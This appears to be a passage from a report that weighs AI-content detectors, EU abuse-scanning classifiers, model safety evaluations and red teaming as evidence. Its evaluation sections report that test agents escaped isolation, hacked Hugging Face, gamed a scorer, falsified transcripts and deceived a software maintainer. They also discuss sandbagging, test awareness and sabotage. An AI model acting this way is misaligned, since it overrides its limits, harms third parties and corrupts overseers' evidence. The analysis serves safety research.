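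Zero false positives in 495 passages is a very good result, but by the rule of three it is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.6% if the passages are independent. They are not fully independent, because each author supplied five. If an author's five passages always got the same result, the test would amount to 99 trials and the upper bound would be 3%. The true bound is probably between 0.6% and 3%.

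It is also unclear how well the results carry over to a classroom. Epoch tested only one method of evasion and did not try paraphrasing tools or manual editing. None of its passages mixed human and AI writing, as many student essays presumably do. The human authors were established writers whose old work is freely available online, so some of it may have been in the detectors' training data. Results on their work also provide little evidence about whether the bias against non-native writers persists. Epoch did not test Turnitin, the detector used in most of the university cases below.

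### Images, video and sound

Detectors for other media look for physical and statistical traces of generation, such as odd textures, unusual frequency patterns, facial movements that are inconsistent between frames, or lips that don't match the voice. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis et al., 2026) reviews this work and identifies performance on unfamiliar generators as the central open problem. Generators of the same family leave similar traces, and a detector trained on them can fail when a new family appears. Platforms also compress and resize files, which can erase the traces or create misleading ones.

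Using several detectors at once is not a reliable fix, because the combination can raise far more false alarms than a single detector. Gazis and colleagues recommend combining detection with provenance records and human procedures. They attribute many failures in practice to treating deepfake detection as a single task. A detector that works on swapped faces, for instance, may be useless against a cloned voice.

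### Universities and the Turnitin score

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added an AI detector in 2023. Australian Catholic University (ACU) was among the universities that used the detector. Turnitin warned on its website that the detector's reports might misidentify text and should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

The Australian broadcaster ABC obtained internal documents and emails indicating that Australian Catholic University regularly relied on the AI detector's report alone. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a paramedicine student who asked for further evidence and received a copy of his own essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate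 jobs.

The documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called those figures "substantially overstated". She said that investigators dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that AI was involved in about half of the confirmed breaches.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If only 10% of referrals were unrelated to AI, and they produced half of the confirmed breaches, then at most 20% of referrals were confirmed as breaches. Adding the quarter that were dismissed still accounts for less than half of the total. Many cases may have ended in some lesser finding, or the 90% figure may be wrong. The 6,000 are referrals, not proven false accusations, and ACU has not said how many of the students were innocent.

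Broadley also said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which the Turnitin score was the only evidence. If so, ACU passes the sole-basis test for its final decisions. But staff must have opened those cases on the score alone, and it was the open case that harmed the nursing student. ACU fails the known-limits test more clearly, since its documents show that it knew of problems with the tool for more than a year before dropping it. Australian Catholic University (2025) announced that staff would lose access to the AI scores from March 17, 2025, initially as a pilot.

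Washington State University does not allow a detector to be the only evidence in a misconduct case. Yet Davis (2026) told instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that 33% of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. The rule protected these students from punishment, but they still had to go through a hearing. The university canceled its contract for the detector in February 2026.

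Davis, the vice provost, also made a small statistical error that overstated the detector's false positives. He multiplied a 1% false positive rate by all 148,547 assessments the university checked in the fall of 2024, and concluded that Turnitin had wrongly flagged almost 1,485. The rate applies only to human-written assessments, so the number should be lower. If a fifth of the assessments were AI-written, the number would be about 1,190. The correction hardly weakens his case, particularly as the 1% comes from Turnitin's own disputed estimate of 1% to 2%.

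The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* stated that if the tool reports 40% of a text as AI-generated, "it is 98% confident that is the case". The 98% was a threshold that the tool's internal scores had to reach before it flagged anything. On the same page, the university said it was still seeking details of the tool's sensitivity and specificity, which are needed to say how often a flag is right. The university's statement fails the claim test, and the error matters because the readers were students who might have to defend themselves against such a score.

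### A supplier's accuracy figure in European lawmaking

A very similar confusion affected a much larger decision in May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let courts or independent authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse. The search software includes trained classifiers like those above, although it doesn't look for AI-generated content. Officials relied on a supplier's account of the classifiers' accuracy.

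The proposal covered three tasks. To find known abuse images, software compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a database, a mature technique. Finding new images requires a classifier, and finding attempts to groom children requires software that recognizes patterns in conversations. For new images, the Commission's impact assessment cited a classifier from Thorn, a US developer of such tools, that could be set to 99.9% precision. *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, by the children's rights organization CRIN, explains that at this precision, 999 of every 1,000 images the tool flags show abuse. It adds that the figure appears to come from Thorn's own bench tests, without independent verification.

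Later publications omitted these qualifications. In June 2023 the European Commission (2023) told the public in an infographic that the "accuracy rate of existing technologies can reach 99.9%", without saying what "accuracy" meant or who had measured it. *Comments of the services of the Commission*, the European Commission's reply to a critical study for the European Parliament, converted the figure into "a 0,1% false positive rate". Its next paragraph correctly explained that the rate referred to flagged messages and not to all messages checked, but that is not what "false positive rate" normally means.

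In 2024, Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. A 0.1% error rate would mean about 26 mistakes if it were the share of flags that are wrong, but about 9.6 million if it were the share of innocent items wrongly flagged. Precision also falls when the material is rarer than it was in the test, so a test result can't be assumed to hold for private messages.

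The Commission had reason to be more careful. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) judged the tools for known material accurate but the tools for new material and grooming "of substantially lower accuracy". The Parliament had a draft of that study in April 2023, two months before the infographic. The Commission replied that, according to the providers, accuracy was "quite high", and it cited 88% for a Microsoft grooming tool.

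Later data did not support 99.9% as a typical figure. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collected error rates from companies that scan voluntarily. Google reported that reviewers rejected 0.54% of flags in 2024, but this figure covers only matching against known images. Only the social app Yubo reported a rate solely for new material and grooming. Its reviewers took no action on 20% of flagged cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Microsoft had too little data to calculate a rate. Meta counted only decisions it reversed, which leaves out mistakes that users did not contest.

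These errors affected some users. In 2023 Meta's EU users appealed against action on about 254,500 items, and the company restored about 11,600. However, the European Commission reports that authorities identified thousands of children in the two years and that companies removed millions of images. It concedes that the data are "insufficient" to determine whether the scanning is proportionate, but concludes that there are no indications that it is disproportionate. The lack of such indications is weak evidence of proportionality when the data are this poor.

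The infographic fails the claim test, and the Commission also failed the known-limits test by publishing it after Parliament's warning. The proposal does better on the sole-basis test because it required an order before any scanning, and staff at a new EU center would review flags before police received them. The proposal did not rest entirely on one bad number, since the case for matching known images never depended on it.

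The EU's permission for voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026 and was revived in July for services without end-to-end encryption, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that officials negotiating permanent rules have provisionally excluded encrypted content but still disagree about whether companies may scan for new material and grooming, the two tasks for which the evidence of accuracy is weakest. The negotiators were supposed to finish on December 8, but Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reported on December 2 that they had not agreed on important points.

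### Detector evidence in court

Courts have so far looked mainly at how a school reached its decision and have hardly examined the detector. The best-known student victory is Orion Newby's case against Adelphi, a private university in New York. Adelphi told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday, and that the professor had also relied on his own experience and the essay's content. On January 28, 2026, a state judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to expunge Newby's record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

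CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat. The law firm Steptoe describes a narrower ruling, saying the court overturned Adelphi's finding because the university had not considered his evidence. If Steptoe is right, the judgment doesn't establish that the detector was wrong, and a university that had the same detector score but gave the student a fair appeal might have won.

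Courts have sided with schools that had evidence beyond a detector score. A federal court in Massachusetts backed a high school whose Turnitin software had flagged a history assignment. The assignment also cited books that did not exist, according to The Decoder's *US court ruling backs schools' right to penalize students for AI cheating*. In Minnesota, an appeals court upheld a student's expulsion over alleged AI use in an exam. The court found substantial evidence for the university's decision, Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*. Faculty members had testified to signs of AI in the answers.

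The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, applies a similar principle in its guidance. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the OIA puts the burden of proof on the university and expects decision makers to understand the software's strengths and limits. None of these rulings sets an acceptable error rate, so a university can't use them to decide which detector to trust.

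### Detectors as one input

The best current detectors are too accurate to ignore. Epoch's test gave a cautious upper bound of 3% on the false positive rate. Even if the true rate were that high, a flag on a text like those Epoch used would multiply the odds that a plainly prompted AI wrote it by about 33. A flag is therefore ample reason to ask a student for drafts or to discuss the essay in person, but not enough to punish anyone, especially where few students cheat. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a student who gives a model a few old essays to imitate has a fair chance of passing.

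Other evidence that a student used AI has to be independent of the detector's score. A nonexistent book in the bibliography is evidence whatever the score, but a lecturer's impression that an essay "sounds like AI" adds much less if the lecturer has already seen a score of 84%. Universities could have a second person read the essay without seeing the score.

Melbourne kept the detector and now follows roughly this approach, requiring staff to consider additional evidence before they report misconduct. The student union's advocacy service told the student magazine Farrago that many allegations in 2023 had rested solely on the detector's score, and that training and reforms in 2025 had improved matters. The University of New England, also in Australia, switched the detector off in February 2026 because it allows unrestricted AI use in learning tasks and tests students' own ability under controlled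 conditions.

More accurate detectors should reduce overreliance if nothing else changes, because the same decision then rests on stronger evidence. But institutions may respond to a better tool by using it more widely and checking its results less. No study seems to have measured which effect is larger. The university examples suggest that accuracy matters less than the rules for using a score. Staff opened cases on scores alone even though detectors were poor and the supplier warned against it. Melbourne's practice improved after it changed its training and policies.

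Trust in AI detectors seems to be spreading beyond what anyone has tested. In July 2026, InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* reported as a finding that 53.6% of Australian submissions had used AI, a figure produced by Turnitin's own detector. The figure may be about right, but good results for other detectors, such as Pangram and GPTZero, don't show that it is.

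A very accurate detector would also leave the innocent students it did flag in a worse position. At Washington State's volume, a false positive rate of 0.1% would still mean up to about 150 wrongly flagged assessments a term, and each student affected would have to persuade a panel that software with an excellent record had made a mistake.

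## Model evaluations as evidence of safety

A model evaluation has to support a claim about what a system will do later, when used by a very large number of people, some of whom want to cause harm, whereas a watermark reading or a detector's flag concerns one text or image that already exists. The claim can be that the model cannot do something harmful or that it will not, and a test of one is often poor evidence about the other.

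### From a feared harm to a release decision

Cyberattacks are a convenient example because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, has described how it tests for them. The fear is that a model could help somebody break into a company's network, or break in without help. As a proxy for a real network, AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks with a protected piece of data (the "flag") hidden inside. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works on its own over many steps) then tries to find the flag.

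How well the agent does depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. AISI has the developer's misuse filters switched off, and until this summer it also gave agents in these tests open internet access, because a human attacker would have both advantages. The score is how often the agent succeeds, or how far it gets. Someone compares the score with a threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a restricted release, and decides who may use the model.

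Suppose the agent never finds the flag. Each step needs an assumption before that failure can count as evidence of safety.

| Step | What people decide or do | What must be true for a failed test to show safety |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Choose which attacks to worry about | The model has no serious route to harm that they overlooked |
| Test task | Build a simulated network | Real targets are no easier for the model than the simulation |
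| Elicitation | Supply tools, instructions and time | Attackers will not get more out of the model than the evaluators did |
| Score | Run the task and grade it | The task is solvable, the grading is right, the model tried, and there were enough runs |
| Threshold | Compare the score with a chosen level | Serious harm does not start below that level |
| Release | Decide who gets the model, and with what safeguards | The model, its tools and its safeguards stay as they were |

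If all six assumptions hold, the evaluators can say that the model is currently unable to do the harmful thing. To say that it will not do it, they must also assume that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

Attackers can also try more often than the evaluators did. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 20 attempts in an evaluation about 82% of the time. An attacker who let it try 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

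A positive result needs far fewer assumptions. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the first release of its model Claude Mythos Preview to "a limited group of critical industry partners" because of the model's skill at computer security tasks, according to HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*. The following week, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on isolated challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. HEAL Security adds that the model was not very different from other recent leading models on individual tasks. If AISI had run only the isolated challenges, it might have taken Mythos Preview for an ordinary improvement.

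A company only has to show that a model can do something dangerous to justify restricting it, but a general release requires the company to defend every row of the table or show that its safeguards will hold even if some rows are wrong.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model is capable of it, but when a model fails, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they brought out everything it can do. The same model may succeed after more training, with better tools or when people find a new way of working with it.

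Evaluations can underestimate what a model is able to do. CyberSecEval 2, for example, is a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known kinds of software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common kind. Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of 20.

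Barnett and Thiergart apply the argument to future models too. In their safety policies, companies tend to assume that a weaker "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one, which leaves time to prepare. But the two abilities may appear together, or closer together than the interval between tests. How a model will behave is even harder to evaluate. A model with aims of its own might use abilities that no human tester found, or deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can set traps in which a model could apparently do harm unobserved, but a model that avoids the trap may have recognized it.

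Barnett and Thiergart partly accept that enough effort can support a limited upper bound on what a model can do. When the concern is misuse of an existing model, the bound only needs to cover what the people misusing it could get it to do, not everything it could do in principle. If evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities and still fail, that is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators may have access to versions without safety training, or permission to train the model specifically for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and they say the evaluators' advantage mostly disappears if attackers steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. They also think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a well-funded state.

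When a team fails to elicit an ability from a model, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the team would probably have found it had it been there. For example, if the model seemed 50% likely to have the ability before the test, and the team would find it 80% of the time when present, a failure lowers that probability to 17%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Evaluators could estimate a team's success rate by hiding a known ability in a model and counting how often a second team finds it.

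Barnett and Thiergart seem right that no test shows the most a model could ever do, but they go too far in denying that a model's failure on a test can be strong evidence that it lacks an ability. A thorough test can support a claim such as "people with these skills, tools and resources are unlikely to get this kind of help from this model". An official can use that claim if someone rechecks it when the tools improve. Such a test offers much less reassurance about a model acting on its own, because the evaluators then have to outdo the model itself.

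### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards of its public products, so that the results would reflect their true capabilities, and in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. The agents escaped and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19.

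In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had shared an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

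Several assumptions in the "score" row failed at once. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* cites an estimate from the full report that this was true of roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs. If the tasks are spread evenly over the programs, even a perfect and honest agent would score only 60% to 70%. A score of 50% would then mean success on 71% to 83% of the solvable tasks, so a reader who assumed every task was solvable would underestimate the model.

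The score could also have been too high. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce a task's correct flag without doing the task. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they did not rely on these flags. Nobody could have detected either problem from the score alone.

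Evaluators normally check a suspicious score against the transcript, but here some agents had tampered with the transcripts as well. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), an agent had falsified the record. All the cases the investigators found were small trials that were easy to notice. The investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones, partly because they had to leave much of the reading to AI models that were often unreliable.

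Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it anyway because they thought it would help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. An evaluator who had asked the agents beforehand whether such an attack was allowed would probably have been told no and wrongly concluded that they would not take part.

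These findings do not measure the rate of misconduct in OpenAI's public products. The research model, which was not intended for release, was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The impossible tasks also gave the agents an unusual reason to look for a way around the rules. The investigators' agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and everything after July 13.

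OpenAI had warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and blocked the known weaknesses, then resumed testing on July 7. The agents found another way out the next day. Because OpenAI changed its controls after the second alert, this isn't a clear failure of the known-limits test, but the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

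### Mythos 5 and the real software project

AISI's incident later the same month had a different cause, since the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models on two ranges, and in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

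Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This 21% is not a reliable estimate of the model's rate of misconduct. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In a number of runs, the evaluators had also misconfigured the instructions, and the agent wrongly believed that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. The misconfigured instructions don't explain every case, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed.

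The same caution applies to the clean results. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of 44. Even if those 44 runs were independent and the five models were alike, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on their rate of overstepping at about 7%.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 actions to try to hack third parties. AISI explains that these actions clustered into a few connected behaviors and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so the count should not be read as 19 separate attacks.

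Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta were connected to the internet by accident. In his view, they all lacked monitoring. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert, but the institute had no dedicated system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

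The earlier Anthropic cases matter for judging what a model believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when in fact it was online. A model that attacked a real system under those instructions had at least been given a reason to think that the system was not real. (Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had found only three of the four, because it missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. A search of about 481 million found no further cases as severe.)

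It was much less clear what Mythos 5 believed, and AISI wrote in August that its evidence was mixed. AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

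The replays weaken the excuse that a model attacked only because it thought everything was fictional and would behave well if it knew otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice seems right, though the replays were also simulations, and the model may have doubted what it was told about real people.

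A separate UK AISI study of sabotage gives another reason not to take a model's account of itself at face value. Researchers gave models a work history that already included sabotage. In the runs where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it presented to the user 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for two older Claude models. The institute does not know why. Because the percentages cover only runs in which the model continued the sabotage, they do not measure how often it did so.

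### Evaluation awareness

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which are which. Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one random test transcript and one random real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

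The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Evaluators have responded with more realistic tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real ones, but still lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

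In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the difference. If greater awareness explains most of it, officials can learn little from the lower attack rate about what the newer models would do in real work.

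Running more tests does not correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 80% of tests. Evaluators will then see misbehavior in about 1% of runs, and more runs will only make their estimate of that 1% more precise.

### Biology and the judgment about a threshold

Bengio and colleagues call the unreliable link between test performance and real-world effects the "evaluation gap". GPT-4 Turbo's first hacking score understated its ability. In biology, the best experiment so far suggests that benchmarks can overstate a model's real-world effects.

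Leading AI models outperform experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether these models also help beginners do physical laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters off.

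Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. This does not show that AI gives novices no help with dangerous biology, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

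Other measurements suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although this difference also fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

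The upper end of that interval is a limited upper bound of the kind Barnett and Thiergart thought hard to get. It makes it unlikely that these models would multiply beginners' completion rate by more than about 2.6 on these tasks in this amount of time. A factor of 2.6 would raise completion from 6.6% without AI to about 17%, and whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would try.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and it is even less suitable as evidence about the models of late 2026. Most of the trial took place before participants got access to GPT-5 in August 2025. The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task, which is the sort of weakness that developers can fix. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Later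 users may be more skilled and have software that guides them through the work. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The finding that this work is very hard for beginners without AI should last longer, and it gives later trials a baseline.

Anthropic has had to make threshold judgments about much newer models. Its safety policy sets a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

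These two judgments need different evidence. A company can treat a model as having reached a threshold as a precaution, without proof, and a mistake mostly leads to unnecessary safeguards. A judgment that a model has not crossed a threshold depends on the whole chain of assumptions. A trial like Hong's bears mainly on the lower threshold, because its participants were beginners repeating known procedures. The higher threshold probably concerns experts attempting something new, and evaluators have no known correct answers for a weapon nobody has made. They have to use substitute tasks and expert opinion, so a statement that a model "did not cross the threshold" is a judgment rather than a direct measurement.

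The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. These positions are compatible because evaluators may be fairly confident that a model they can test is not yet dangerous in a particular way, yet have no good reason to expect a warning before the next model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about precursors, and the 2025 trial does not answer it.

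### What officials have said about results

UK AISI is part of a government department, so its public summaries are official statements, and readers can compare them with the research behind them. In one summary, the institute reported that it had tested three Claude models for sabotage of AI safety research and "found no instances of misaligned research sabotage". It called this "encouraging initial evidence" but added that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success, which its method might not catch. The technical case study lists evaluation awareness and the limited range of scenarios as limitations. The summary passes the claim test and is a good model for others because the main reason to doubt the result appears alongside it.

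The wording about the Mythos 5 incident became less careful over time. The August technical report, in a passage quoted by Willison, stated that "to the best of our knowledge" no real-world harm resulted. The public post that month was equally cautious and mentioned that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. In October the institute wrote simply that "no real-world harm was caused". Unless the later investigation settled the question, the evidence does not support this stronger claim, since the search for harm could have missed some. The failure is mild because no decision seems to have depended on the missing qualification. AISI still called the incident serious and changed its testing.

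Callahan reports that US Congressman Ted Lieu said the institute's findings added urgency to his AI bill. AISI had cautioned that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. Lieu's statement is compatible with that caution. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can deceive real people in pursuit of a task, and it is a fair reason to want closer control of testing. It would not support a claim about how often public products do this. The bill also predates the incident, so it did not rest on this result alone.

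Companies' statements can have the same problem. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on Mythos Preview on April 7 and corrected it three days later to clarify that its red teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system.

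## Red teaming as evidence of safety

When a company says it "red-teamed" its system, readers can't tell what the testers attacked, how long they spent or what they would have counted as a failure. Anthropic's correction about its monitoring system concerned what the testers had attacked. The term is vague partly because its meaning had changed before it reached AI policy.

### From war games to prompts

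In the early 19th century, the Prussian army practiced with a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from this game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to challenge accepted assumptions. They can do this without breaking anything, for instance by showing that a plan works only if the enemy behaves as expected.

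In computer security, red teaming still involves playing the enemy but mostly no longer involves arguing against plans. A security red team imitates a real attacker. It attacks the network and may also send deceptive emails to staff or try to enter the building. It also tests whether the defenders notice.

In AI, the term usually means something much narrower. At DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, CSET (2024) found that most people used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for adversarial prompting, or typing inputs that might get a language model to produce what its developer has forbidden. This leaves out theft of the model, tampering with its training data and attacks on the surrounding software. A chatbot that refuses every harmful request may still leak a customer's data through a plug-in. Majumdar and colleagues add that companies test too late, after the system has been built, when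 the team can no longer usefully ask whether building it was a good idea.

### DEF CON 2023 and the executive order

The White House backed a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON in August 2023. Eight companies supplied language models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them for grading. Judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals.)

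ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported success rates from 76% for getting a chatbot to do faulty math down to 20% for getting it to excuse human rights violations. These are not the chatbots' failure rates, because contestants submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded. Across all conversations, the success rate was about 15%, and that rate still applies only to people who were trying to cause a failure.

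Contestants also divided their effort very unevenly. They held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number and only 275 about misinformation on citizens' rights, so the contest provides much less evidence about the second problem. The final report, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), notes that some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with additional safety layers. It describes its analysis as preliminary.

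The White House drew conclusions before that analysis existed. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an official of its science office wrote that the results were still being analyzed, but that the event had demonstrated that external red teaming "can be an effective tool to identify novel AI risks". The event had shown that a crowd can find failures, but the evidence didn't support "novel", because the organizers had chosen the 21 kinds of failure in advance. This is a mild failure of the claim test, and Mislove did disclose that the analysis was unfinished.

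Two months later, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that this is broader than the security meaning, since adversarial methods are usual under the order but not required. The government was thus extending the term to almost any organized search for flaws at a time when practitioners were narrowing it to prompting. OpenAI, which has used outside red teams since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, quotes the government's definition in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

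The order told the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to report results to the government. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report any red-team tests they had chosen to run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication, but the order did not require them to run any. It also set no pass mark and did not make release depend on a result. ITPro Today overstated this by describing a duty to perform the tests and report the results before release. The reporting requirement was a reasonable way for the government to gather information, even though the evidence was imperfect.

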